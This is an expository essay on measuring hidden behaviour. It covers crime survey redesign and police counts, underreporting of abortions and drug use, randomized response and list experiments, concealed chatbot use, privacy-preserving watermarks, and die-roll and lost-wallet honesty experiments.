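Redesigning the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) greatly changed its estimates for some crimes. For 2024, the new version found 910,530 sexual assaults, 62% more than the old version, according to *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026). It also found 30% more simple assaults and 31% more other thefts, but about the same number of robberies and aggravated assaults. *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026) notes that the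 gap was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported. This makes sense if the incidents people don't report to the police are also the ones they don't mention, or don't remember, until an interviewer asks in the right way.

Vehicle theft doesn't fit this pattern, because victims report most vehicle thefts to the police, yet the new version of the survey found 42% more of them than the old one. The old version may have missed some. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, had already noted that police record more vehicle thefts than the survey does. Stolen company cars could not fully explain the gap, because about 90% of victims in police data are individuals.

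The old version of the survey found about 0.9 sexual assaults per robbery and the new one finds about 1.5, so changing the questions changed which crime appeared more common. The increase in sexual assaults is only just larger than sampling error would explain, but it is in the expected direction.

The new version of the survey has been the only one in use since January 2025. Truman and Tapp give preliminary figures of 7.5 million violent and 14.9 million property victimizations for that year, but do not say how many the police learned of. Final figures are due in 2027. A government shutdown prevented the October and November interviews, and participation fell again, to about 41% of those selected.

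### Comparing the survey with police counts

A crime that a victim reports can still be missing from police statistics if the police don't record it. In principle, comparing the survey with those statistics should show how often this happens. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) compares the two. For 2024, the survey estimates 8.9 serious violent crimes per 1,000 people, excluding simple assault. Victims said the police knew about 5.3 of these, while the police recorded 3.7 per 1,000.

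Part of the drop from 5.3 to 3.7 comes from different denominators. The police rate is per 1,000 residents of any age, and the survey rate is per 1,000 people aged 12 or over. Lohr gives the FBI's count as 1,211,345 violent crimes, which comes to 4.2 per 1,000 people aged 12 or over. The survey's 95% range for crimes known to the police is 4.1 to 6.6, so sampling error could account for the rest of the gap. The police surely fail to record some crimes they hear about, but this comparison is too imprecise to measure how many.

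The two sources can disagree sharply about a single year. From 2021 to 2022, the FBI's figures showed violent crime falling by 2%, while the survey showed serious violence rising by 75%. Lauritsen and Lopez attribute part of the gap to the survey's practice of assigning a crime to the year of the interview, which counted many attacks from late 2021 in the 2022 total. Assigning them to the year they happened raises the survey's 2021 rate from 4.7 per 1,000 to 6.1. The FBI's 2021 data were also incomplete. It changed its reporting system that year, and the police agencies that sent it data covered only about 65% of the population.

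Police records and the victim survey agree much better over decades. Both show serious violence falling steeply after 1993, and since 2000 the police rate has not differed for any sustained period from the survey's rate for crimes known to the police. They agreed less before then. Lauritsen and Lopez cite research suggesting that police-recorded violence rose between 1973 and 1992 partly because the police got better at recording it. If so, Quetelet's ratio of recorded to total crime was rising, and anyone relying on police files alone would have mistaken the whole increase for a rise in violence.

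### What victims cannot tell an interviewer

Surveys can't ask murder victims about the crime, but this does little harm because death certificates count homicides independently of the police. Lohr reports that the homicide rate fell in 2024 by 13.5% according to death certificates and by 15% according to the FBI.

Crimes that no victim knows about are a bigger problem. Drug sales and bribes suit both parties, and tax evasion takes a little from everyone. The survey also leaves out crimes against businesses, including shoplifting and petty theft by employees. It doesn't cover children under 12, prisoners or homeless people, some of whom probably suffer a great deal of violence.

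Victims keep some crimes from survey interviewers as well as from the police. Lohr gives the example of domestic violence, where the abuser may be in the next room when the interviewer phones or visits the home.

This kind of silence makes the survey's reporting percentages too high if people who hide a crime from the police are also more likely to hide it from an interviewer. Suppose victims tell interviewers about every sexual assault they reported to the police, but only half of those they didn't. Then for every 100 sexual assaults the survey picks up, it misses about 76 more, and the share known to the police is about 13%, not 23.6%. The one-half is invented and nobody knows the real number, but the 62% increase under the new questionnaire suggests that the old one missed a good many.

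### Asking the offenders

Victim surveys count crimes, but they are a poor guide to how many people commit them. A thousand thefts could be the work of a thousand people or of ten. To estimate the number of offenders, including those who were never caught, researchers have to ask the general population about crimes they have committed.

In the early 1940s, the sociologist Austin Porterfield listed 55 offenses from the files of 2,049 young people who had been through the juvenile courts around Fort Worth, Texas, and asked 337 college students whether they had ever committed any of them. All of them had, though few had ever been in trouble with the law. For *Our Law-Abiding Law-Breakers* (1947), James Wallerstein and Clement Wyle asked 1,698 adults about 49 offenses. Almost everyone admitted to at least one, and 64% of the men and 29% of the women admitted to at least one felony. These were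 not random samples, and a person who ticked "theft" might have been thinking of a stolen apple. Even so, the results made it hard to maintain that lawbreakers are a small and separate class of people.

In the late 1950s James Short and Ivan Nye gave high school students a standard checklist of delinquent acts. They found little connection between how much delinquency the students admitted and how well off their parents were, although the children in reform schools were disproportionately poor. One explanation was that the police and courts were biased. Hindelang, Hirschi and Weis argued in *Correlates of Delinquency* (1979) that much of the conflict between self-reports and official records was an illusion. The checklists consisted mostly of minor misbehavior such as skipping school, while police files tended to record serious crime, so the two were measuring different things. A mismatch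 between them is therefore not proof of bias, though it doesn't rule bias out.

One way to test whether people answer these checklists truthfully is to see whether they admit to offenses already in their police files. When Hindelang, Hirschi and Weis did this with teenagers in Seattle, most of those with police records admitted to offending, but Black boys left out a larger share of their recorded offenses than white boys did. Later studies elsewhere have had mixed results. The files could also be wrong, so a boy who denies an offense on his record may not have committed it. The test also can't check the answers of people who have kept their offenses from everyone.

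Official records miss many offenders. The *Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development* followed 411 boys from a working-class part of London from the age of eight. By the age of 32, 96% had admitted to at least one offense that could have led to a conviction, but only about a third had been convicted.

National surveys with better samples produce lower numbers. *Offending in England and Wales* (Budd, Sharp and Mayhew, 2005) reports on interviews with about 12,000 people aged 10 to 65, who typed their answers to sensitive questions into a laptop. About 41% said they had ever committed one of the listed offenses, which included theft, assault, vandalism and selling drugs, and 10% said they had done so in the past year. For the third *International Self-Report Delinquency Study*, carried out mainly in the 2010s, more than 60,000 pupils in 27 countries filled in the same questionnaire at school.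 The questionnaire describes acts in everyday words, so countries with different criminal codes can be compared, but a classroom survey tends to miss pupils who skip school.

The drop from "almost everyone" in 1947 to 41% in 2003 is weak evidence that people had become more honest, because the surveys used different lists of offenses. More people will admit to at least one offense when the list is longer and includes pettier ones.

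### Whether there is a true count

Some criminologists conclude from this that there is no true amount of crime for a measure to get right or wrong, because each measure defines crime in its own way. Biderman and Reiss leaned toward this view in 1967. They regarded the victim survey, then new, as another institution that sorts people's accounts by its own rules, much as a police station does.

CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026) reports a fall in violent crime excluding simple assault. With simple assault included, Truman and Tapp's rate fell by about 10%, which is not statistically significant. Definitions matter even more for sexual assault. In the old questionnaire, the detailed incident report did not ask about psychological pressure or about victims who were too drunk to consent. More interviewing would not have settled whether those incidents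 belonged in the total.

If two definitions give two counts, the question "how much crime is there?" is incomplete, but it doesn't follow that the question has no answer once crime is defined. Some number of cars were taken without their owners' permission in 2024, and that number would be the same if nobody had counted them. The measures also seem to track something real. Lauritsen and Lopez found little difference between burglary rates from police records and from victims who said they had called the police, although the two come from separate organizations using separate methods. This agreement would be a strange coincidence if counting created the crime.

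The skeptics have a stronger case on assault and sexual assault, where two people who were both present may sincerely disagree about what happened. For these crimes, it is more honest to report a range of counts, each with its definition, than a single number.

Part of this dispute doesn't matter for a learner trying to infer values. It needs data on how often people hit their partners, and that frequency doesn't depend on how the law defines assault. Measuring it still requires deciding whether a shove counts as a hit.

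## Surveys on sex, drugs and other sensitive habits

Most private habits, unlike burglaries, have no victim who can report them to an interviewer. Researchers who want to know how many people have used cocaine or had an abortion must ask people directly, and some will deny it. In a few cases another source gives the true number, so researchers can work out how much people underreport. They have also invented ways of asking that make honest answers safer, but these methods have serious problems.

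### Why people mislead a confidential survey

The review *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design and whether the person has anything embarrassing to report. People often remember the truth but edit it before they answer. *Detecting underreporters of abortions and miscarriages* (Yan and Tourangeau, 2022) says they are more likely to do this when an interviewer asks the questions, when they have broken a social norm and when they accept that norm themselves. For example, a smoker who is ashamed of smoking has more reason to lie than one who sees nothing wrong with it.

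Fear of disapproval produces social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. A promise of confidentiality mainly eases the fear of punishment and does little to ease the fear of disapproval when the interview is in person.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort their answers only if they have an audience in mind, believe it could learn or guess their answer, believe it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. The audience might be the interviewer, a spouse within earshot, the government or the respondents themselves. A question that is harmless in one country can therefore be dangerous to answer in another.

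Social desirability bias can also lead people to report good conduct that never happened. In a 1952 American election survey, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but turnout was 63%. Faulty memory and a shortage of nonvoters in the sample may explain part of the gap, though recent comparisons with individual voting records suggest that false answers are a major cause. The bias formula doesn't cover this error because it assumes that the record contains nothing false.

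### Checking answers against known facts

Abortion is one of the best checks on survey answers because clinics count the procedures. *Abortion Reporting in the United States* (Lindberg, Kost and colleagues, 2020) compared women's answers in three national surveys with totals from the Guttmacher Institute, a research organization that tries to contact every abortion provider in the country and misses an estimated 4% of abortions. It also compared reported births with official birth records. Few women have reason to hide a child, so if a survey matches the birth records but counts too few abortions, it's likely that the sample was representative and that women left abortions out of their answers.

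| Survey | How it asked about abortion | Births reported, as a share of the true number | Abortions reported, as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Survey of Family Growth | Interviewer | 107% | 40% |
| National Survey of Family Growth | Computer | – | 72% |
| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, US-born women | Computer | 108% | 33% |
| Add Health | Computer | 71% | 31% |

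The first survey is the largest, with 23,579 women interviewed between 2006 and 2015. Add Health also missed many births, so part of its shortfall in abortions is probably due to women missing from the sample.

Abortion was legal throughout the United States in those years, and Lindberg and colleagues think fear of disapproval was the most likely reason women did not report abortions. Catholic women reported 29% of their abortions to interviewers, compared with 47% for women with no religion. Women also reported 78% of abortions at 13 weeks or later but only 36% of those before nine weeks, perhaps because some described early abortions as miscarriages. As the Law of Extremity predicts, their answers make late abortions look about twice as common, relative to early ones, as they really are.

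*The Impact of Abortion Underreporting on Pregnancy Data and Related Research* (Desai, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 18% of pregnancies during this period ended in abortion. If women reported about 40% of their abortions and all their other pregnancies to interviewers, abortions would make up about 8% of reported pregnancies. A learner that treated these reports as complete, with β = 1, would underestimate the reward for abortion relative to giving birth by about 0.9.

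Researchers have also checked individual answers. Yan and Tourangeau describe an earlier study whose sample included women known to have had an abortion. Fewer than 75% of these women said they had ever had one, and only about half reported one in the correct time period.

The evidence on drug use is less precise. Blair and colleagues cite Tourangeau and Yan's finding that 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their use. If everyone who underreported denied using drugs outright, a researcher would have to multiply the number of admitted users by 1.4 to 3.3 to get the true number.

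### Answering a computer instead of a person

The simplest protection is to stop the interviewer from hearing the answer. In an audio computer-assisted self-interview, the person listens to the questions through headphones and enters the answers on a computer.

*Asking Sensitive Questions*, an early experiment by Tourangeau and Smith, compared surveys given by an interviewer, a silent computer and a computer with audio among more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois. People were about equally willing to take part in each version. Those who used a computer were more likely to admit to illegal drug use, and the gap between men and women in reported sex partners was smaller among them. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, both must have nearly the same average number of opposite-sex partners, so a smaller gap suggests more accurate answers.

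The National Survey of Family Growth asks women about abortion twice, first through an interviewer and then by computer. The share of abortions reported rose from 40% with the interviewer to 72% with the computer, but privacy may not explain the whole increase because the computer question was also simpler. The interviewer asked for a full history of pregnancies with dates, while the computer asked only how many abortions the woman had had in the past five years. French and British research suggests that women report more abortions when asked directly than when asked for a full history. The other two surveys asked for dates by computer and recovered only about a third of abortions, so privacy alone does not ensure honest answers.

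Yan and Tourangeau examined the answers of the 11,300 women who took part from 2011 to 2015. Of those who reported an abortion in the past five years, 422 told both the interviewer and the computer, 273 told only the computer and 39 told only the interviewer. About 8% of the women who told the interviewer did not tell the computer. If the same percentage of women who did not tell the interviewer also did not tell the computer, only about 25 women would have told neither, and about 61% of all the women who had an abortion would have told the interviewer.

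The clinic totals for the same years imply a much lower figure, with women telling interviewers about only 41% of abortions. The comparison is rough, since one percentage counts women and the other counts abortions, but it suggests that many women did not report their abortions to either the interviewer or the computer. Yan and Tourangeau also used statistical models to try to detect these women. The models classified 703 to 741 women as having had an abortion, at most seven more than the 734 who had reported one at least once.

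Shame probably doesn't explain all the inconsistency. Women were about as inconsistent about miscarriages as about abortions, although miscarriage carries much less stigma. In research that Yan and Tourangeau cite, about a third of people who had an abortion kept it secret, compared with 7% of those who had a miscarriage. The computer grouped miscarriages with stillbirths and ectopic pregnancies, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

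### Randomized response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, a method that hides the truth about each person even from the researcher. Suppose a bag holds ten cards. Seven read "Have you ever used cocaine?" and three read "Is it true that you have never used cocaine?" Each person draws a card, keeps it hidden, answers yes or no and puts it back.

If everyone answers their card honestly, users say yes 70% of the time and nonusers say yes 30% of the time. If p is the share of people who have used cocaine, then

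share saying yes = 0.70 × p + 0.30 × (1 − p) = 0.30 + 0.40 × p

If 38% say yes, p is (0.38 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40, or 20%. The researcher learns the share of users without learning who they are. Someone who says yes has a 37% chance of being a user, compared with 20% for a person picked at random, so a yes is weak evidence against anyone. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) connects this to a formal standard called local differential privacy, which limits how much more likely one kind of person can be than another to give the same answer. With these cards, a user is at most 2.3 times as likely as a nonuser to give any particular answer.

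The cards add a lot of random error. With 1,000 people, the 95% margin around the 20% estimate is about ±7.5 percentage points, compared with ±2.5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. Matching that precision would take about nine times as many people. The cards may still be the better choice, because if only 60% of users admitted it when asked directly, the direct question would give an estimate of 12% however many people took part.

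The method also depends on people following the instructions. Suppose 20% have used cocaine, but one person in ten distrusts the cards and says no whatever they draw. The share saying yes then falls to 34.2%, and the estimate falls to 10.5%. Now suppose nobody has used cocaine, but one person in ten answers at random. The share saying yes then rises to 32%, giving an estimate of 5%. Such errors are plausible because the procedure can confuse or even irritate people, as Rinken et al. note in *Response Error in a List Experiment*.

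The second example is a problem for researchers who use the "more is better" test, which judges a protective design by whether it produces more admissions than a direct question. Wolter and Diekmann argue in *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* that a design can do well on this test by counting innocent people as guilty.

### The list experiment

The list experiment, which the survey researcher Judith Droitcour Miller introduced in 1984, replaces the cards with a count. Blair and colleagues illustrate it with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. Interviewers read one group a list of four things that might have happened to them during the campaign, such as politicians putting up posters nearby, and asked how many had happened, but not which. A second group heard the same list plus "You received money from a party or politician."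 For a third group, the extra item was voting for a party or politician because of such a payment.

Each person heard a randomly assigned list, so the groups should have been similar. Any increase in the average count is therefore an estimate of the share of people for whom the extra item was true. Based on the counts Blair and colleagues reprint, the first group averaged 1.73 and the second 1.93, which implies that about 20% received money. The third averaged 1.96, which implies that about 23% voted for someone because of money.

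The estimated share of people who sold their votes is higher than the share who received money, which is impossible, but both estimates have a margin of about ±10 points, so the difference is well within the error. When interviewers asked directly, about as many people admitted receiving money as the list experiment implied, but clearly fewer admitted that it had influenced their vote, apparently because that was more embarrassing to admit.

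In a list experiment, a person to whom every item applies reveals this by giving the highest possible number. Hiding the answer from an interviewer also doesn't help someone who won't admit the act to themselves. The method assumes that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how people count the others and that they report the total honestly.

Bell and Bishai (2019), in *Can a List Experiment Improve Validity of Abortion Measurement?*, ran a list experiment with 6,035 women in Rajasthan, India. It estimated that 1.8% had ever had an abortion, although 3.5% reported one when asked directly. They suspect that the women counted items differently on the longer list. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) reports that most of the list experiments it examined violated the method's assumptions. It proposes instead asking everyone three related questions and allowing for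 false answers, and applies this to sexual orientation.

Blair and colleagues are more positive, since 160 of the 166 list experiments they could check passed a standard test for one of these violations. But they acknowledge that researchers may not have published or shared their failures. Another useful check is to add an item that should be false for everyone, as Chupilkin (2026) did in *Hidden Topics* when he adapted list experiments to language models. If adding the item raises the average count, the answers depend on the length of the list.

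List experiments are very noisy even when people cooperate. Blair and colleagues calculate that, in a typical case, a list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive item on one, roughly halves the variance. Of the 264 experiments they collected, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate, even allowing for dishonest answers.

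### Why small average gaps can be misleading

Blair and colleagues found only modest differences between the results of list experiments and direct questions. The list experiments' estimates were on average 4 percentage points higher where researchers expected people to underreport something, and 12 points lower where they expected exaggeration. If people hid a great deal when asked directly, list experiments should on average produce much higher estimates.

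The gaps varied widely by topic. People overstated their support for authoritarian governments by an average of 14 points and underreported vote buying by 8. For prejudice against gay people, the average gaps were 1 or 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which surprised Blair and colleagues. They give no separate averages for sex or drug use because each remaining category had fewer than three studies.

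Other reviews are somewhat more favorable to the method. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (2019) combines 246 results and finds that people are 8.9 points more likely to select a sensitive item in a list experiment than when asked directly. Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, also found an average improvement across 303 estimates, but the results varied too much for them to be confident that the method would work in a new study. All the studies they reviewed relied on some version of the "more is better" assumption.

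Expressing the gaps as ratios removes much of the apparent conflict between a gap of 4 percentage points and the finding that women leave out 60% of their abortions. The gap in percentage points is the true prevalence multiplied by the share of people who deny the behavior among those who engaged in it, so it must be small for anything rare. In Yan and Tourangeau's data, about 4.1% of women reported a recent abortion to an interviewer and 6.2% reported one on a computer. The gap is only about 2 points, but the rate reported on the computer is about 50% higher.

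The bias depends on the ratio of the true rate to the reported rate. If 50% of people admit to something that 54% do, a learner with β = 1 will underestimate its reward by only 0.08. If 1% admit to something that 5% do, the gap is still 4 points, but the error is 1.6. A typical list experiment with 2,000 people has a margin of about ±8 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish 1% from 5%. For rare, stigmatized acts, the clinic counts are much better evidence of how much people hide, and they suggest that surveys miss a large share.

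### Secrets and their audiences

Psychologists including Michael Slepian and colleagues define secrecy as the intention to keep information from at least one other person. A secret can occupy someone's mind even when nobody is asking about it, so actively concealing it is only part of keeping it. Researchers have studied even mild secrets, such as eating snacks or meat or buying counterfeit goods.

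People keep many secrets from some people but not others. A woman may tell her sister about an abortion but not her employer, and a teenager may tell friends about cannabis but not a parent. The chance that a source records an act therefore depends on who the person expects to see that source. Anyone can see a public record, so it will miss even things that people keep from only one or two others.

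### Hidden use of AI

Concealed AI use is a recent example of sensitive behavior, and the social norms around it are still unsettled. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 180 chatbot users, and 112 of them (62%) said they had kept some use secret. Participants described 125 cases. The largest group, 36%, involved sensitive subjects such as sex or health, where people often wanted to hide the conversation more than the fact that they had used AI. Other participants hid their use from bosses, colleagues or romantic partners. One woman felt guilty because her spouse believed she had written love letters that came from ChatGPT.

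Zhang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 300 users in December 2023 and January 2024. They randomly assigned 50 people to each of six imaginary situations and asked participants whether they would mention using a chatbot and whether they would prefer to hide it even if someone asked.

| Task | Would not mention it | Would hide it even if asked |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | 40% | 16% |
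| School work | 62% | 50% |
| Creative writing | 66% | 52% |
| Work tasks | 68% | 46% |
| Academic writing | 70% | 50% |
| Personal and social messages | 92% | 70% |

Asking people both whether they would mention a behavior and whether they would hide it if asked helps to separate what they conceal from what they find too dull to bring up. Many people would not mention using a chatbot to look something up, presumably because it is too ordinary, but few would hide it if asked. Most of those who would not mention using one for school work would also hide it if asked.

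Expected disapproval seemed to matter more than people's own misgivings. Only 10% of the school-work group thought that using a chatbot this way was wrong, but 70% thought that others would find it unethical or inappropriate. In a statistical model of all six groups, expected judgment by others accounted for 89% of the task's effect on active concealment, and people's own judgment had no significant effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers randomly assigned the tasks but not the beliefs, and the model fit poorly on one standard measure.

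If the 10% figure reflects honest answers and these users are typical, they greatly overestimated how many others disapproved. Concealment can sustain this mistake, because when people hide their own use, it looks rarer and less acceptable to everyone else.

With 50 people in each group, the figure of 70% for hiding personal messages has a margin of error of about ±13 points. The experiment measures willingness to hide AI use in an imagined situation. People may behave differently in real life, so it can't show how much use they actually hide. Attitudes to AI may also have changed in the almost three years since the experiment.

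Han and Hashimoto study that question without surveying anyone. They adapt randomized response to watermarks, the statistical patterns that developers build into an AI model's text. Ordinary watermarks can identify a single text as AI-written, so people who want to hide their AI use have a reason to paraphrase the text. Han and Hashimoto's watermark is deliberately too weak to identify individual texts but strong enough to estimate how common AI text is in a large collection.

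In a simple version of the watermark, a secret key labels about half of all possible texts "green" and the rest "red". The system gives the user any green text the model produces, but sometimes discards a red one and tries again. At one privacy setting, about 73% of watermarked texts are green, compared with 50% of human texts. The calculation from the cocaine example can then estimate how many essays in a large batch were written by AI. If 57% of the essays are green, the AI-written share is about (0.57 − 0.50) ÷ (0.73 − 0.50), or 30%.

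In a test on general web text at that setting, the typical error was about 4 percentage points. With only 100 essays and weaker privacy protection, it was about 11 points. The method counts only text from models whose developers add the watermark, so a student could avoid being counted by using a model without one.

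## Experiments on conduct that nobody can observe

Surveys can count hidden acts only if people will admit to them in some form. Economists and psychologists also run experiments that give people a chance to cheat in private, then work out from the group's results how many did. Nobody has to confess, and the researcher never learns who cheated.

### How dice reveal hidden lies

Suppose 600 people each roll a die where nobody else can see it, and a researcher pays $10 to anyone who reports a five. If everyone is honest, about 100 people will report one. Suppose 200 do. About 100 of them must be lying, and they come from the 500 or so who rolled something else, so about 20% of the people who could gain by lying did so. In general,

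share who lie = (share reporting a five − 1/6) × 6/5

Someone who reports a five in this example is as likely to have rolled one as not, so the report doesn't reveal whether that person lied. As with the cards in randomized response, the researcher can still estimate the total. The number of lies can be estimated because the researcher knows how often each number would come up if everyone reported honestly. Researchers rarely know what honest reports would look like outside the laboratory.

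The estimate is also far too imprecise to detect something that only one person in a hundred does. Its 95% margin of error is about ±5 percentage points with 600 people and ±14 with 60.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, used a version with more room for small lies. They asked 389 students in Zurich to roll a die, with the first roll setting their pay for filling in a questionnaire. A roll of one to five paid that many Swiss francs, then worth about 80 cents each, and a six paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room. They also invited the students to keep rolling, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing didn't reveal the first roll.

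| Francs claimed | Expected if everyone is honest | Share of students who claimed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.0% |

The average claim was 3.52 francs. Honest students would have averaged 2.50, and students who cared only about money would all have claimed 5.

A student who rolled a six had the most to gain by lying. If nobody falsely reported a six, the 6.4% who reported one were about 39% of those who rolled it, and Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi take this as the share of students who were honest whatever they rolled. By the formula above, at most 22% would have claimed the highest payoff whatever they rolled. Others lied but claimed only four francs, so that claim was also more common than a fair die would produce.

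The remaining 61% did not necessarily all lie. Some rolled a five and had no need to, and others might have lied about a six but not about a three. The surplus of four- and five-franc claims implies that at least 29% of the students gave a false number. The upper limit is about 51%, assuming that nobody lied after rolling a five and that anyone who lied after a better roll would also have lied after a six.

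People may claim four francs to disguise a lie, since four looks less suspicious than five. Modesty may also play a part. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let another 34 students choose a payment from zero to five francs, with no die roll to report, and five students took less than the maximum.

The pattern hardly changed when the researchers tripled the stakes or had each claim reduce another student's payment instead of the experiment's budget. These groups had only about 80 students each, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. But among 111 people who took part twice, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second.

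### Averages over many experiments

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) found that people who could lie for money without getting caught took, on average, only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. The paper combined 90 studies of private die rolls, coin tosses and similar tasks, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. If the highest report paid $1 and honest reports averaged 50 cents, participants would average about 62 cents. This result contradicts economists' decades-old assumption that people who cannot get caught will report whatever pays best.

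The size of the largest possible gain, which ranged from a few cents to $50, made almost no difference to the results. Abeler and colleagues also found that people who reported many times made slightly lower claims, the opposite of what happened when the Zurich students came back, so it is unclear whether practice makes people less honest.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined 565 experiments. With a die that pays a dollar per spot, people claimed an average of $4.24, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone claimed the maximum. When a coin toss decided the payment, 66% reported the winning side, which implies that about 31% of the losers lied. Gerlach and colleagues estimated that 52% of people lied in die-roll experiments, but this is an upper limit because they calculated it from the people with the worst rolls. They also found signs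 of publication bias, and correcting for it lowered the average die-roll claim, so people may stop even further short of the most profitable lie than the published results suggest.

In most of these experiments, lying costs only the researcher money. Gerlach and colleagues also reviewed games in which one participant advises another on which of two options to choose, knowing that good advice will cost the adviser money. About 51% of the advisers sent a false message, so many people lie even when it harms another participant. The share fell by about one percentage point for each extra dollar that the other participant stood to lose.

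Research on dishonesty has had fabrication scandals. In the best-known case, a journal retracted a 2012 paper on honesty pledges in 2021, after other researchers showed that some of its data were fake. Dozens of separate teams have run die-roll and coin-toss experiments, so one fabricated dataset could not change the overall averages much.

### Small stakes and student volunteers

Students took part in about 77% of the experiments that Gerlach and colleagues collected. This seems to be a limited problem, because other people behaved much like students in most of the tasks. Older people were more honest, by about 0.28 percentage points per year of age, or 10 points between a 24-year-old and a 60-year-old.

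The experimental situation limits these findings more than the sample does. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The science of honesty*, note that most of the evidence comes from people who are alone and cannot get caught. An embezzler or a tax cheat runs some risk, may need accomplices and can gain thousands of dollars. Shalvi and colleagues cite an experiment in which many people refused to tell a single lie for €150, but many frauds involve far more money. They also cite research on lies that two or more people had to tell together, in which about a fifth of 2,716 participants lied as much as they could.

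Abeler and colleagues list several studies in which people who cheated more in these tasks also cheated more outside the laboratory. The tasks therefore seem to give some indication of who is likely to cheat, but much less of how often people cheat in ordinary life, where the temptations and risks are different.

Die-roll experiments are also poor at detecting rare behavior. If one person in 200 would steal a large sum from an employer, a sample of 389 would include about two such people, and their claims would be indistinguishable from the random variation of the dice. A small minority can cause serious harm, but an average over ordinary volunteers cannot measure what that minority would do. The experiments are reasonable evidence about padding an expense claim, weak evidence about major fraud and almost no evidence about violence.

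### Lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, tested honesty in people who did not know they were in an experiment. Their assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, hotels, post offices, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, the assistant told an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left without giving a name.

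The wallets were transparent card cases that each held a grocery list, a key and three business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. Cohn and colleagues counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and no country showed a statistically significant decrease. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the reporting rate rose again. They then asked 299 members of the public and 279 academic economists to predict the American results.

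| Money in the wallet | Reported in the US, UK and Poland | Public's forecast for the US | Economists' forecast for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

The forecasts were for one country and the actual figures combine three, so the direction of change is more informative than the levels. The public expected people to become less honest as the sum grew. The economists expected little change on average, and only 29% of them correctly predicted that honesty would rise.

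The researchers collected some of the reported wallets to check whether employees had emailed the owner but kept the cash, and more than 98% of the money was there. Concern for the owner explains part of the result, since employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key, which is useful only to the owner. In a separate survey, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and colleagues conclude that a larger sum makes theft more tempting but also makes it harder for people to avoid seeing themselves as thieves.

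These employees were at work, and looking after lost property may have been part of their job. As Scientific American noted, the experiment does not show what passersby do with wallets they find in the street.

The most serious dispute is over the use of email to measure honesty. Reporting rates by country ranged from 14% to 76%, with China the lowest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Controversies Over Civic Honesty Measurement*, repeated the experiment in China and also tried to recover the wallets. According to NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底*, a Chinese news report, only 27.4% of the owners received an email, but the researchers recovered 77.8% of the wallets. Many employees had apparently put the wallet somewhere safe and waited for the owner.

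Members of the original team defended email as a measure of honesty in their reply, *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"* (2023). Employees who emailed the owner returned the wallet with nothing missing 88% of the time, compared with 64% of those who did not. Email is therefore a sign of honesty, but most of the people who never wrote also gave everything back. Handing over a wallet when someone comes for it is an easier test than contacting a stranger, though. The reply also showed that a statistical error had produced the Chinese team's finding that wallets were more likely to come back in more collectivist parts of China.

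Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, tried a different means of contact. They marked each of 660 wallets with a code that let the finder reach the owner through WeChat, the messaging app that most Chinese people use every day. Finders reported 59.3% of the wallets, compared with 7% of the Chinese wallets without money in the original experiment. The researchers warn against comparing the two rates directly, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

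The email count therefore misses some honest acts, and the number it misses probably varies between countries, which makes the international ranking unreliable. The finding that people send more emails when the wallet holds money is better supported, because it comes from comparing wallets within each country and the Chinese replication also found it.

### Popitz on the benefits of ignorance

If hidden violations are common, revealing this might encourage more of them. The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in 1968 that social norms survive partly because nobody knows how often people break them. In *"The Preventive Effect of Ignorance" on the Compliance with Social Norms*, Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut divide his argument into two claims, that people underestimate how often others break the rules and that this ignorance keeps the rules stable. If every act of tax evasion, fare dodging,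 bribery and adultery came to light, the norms against them might lose their legitimacy and eventually collapse. Punishment would also become less effective, because a penalty carries little disgrace when all of a person's neighbors have received it too.

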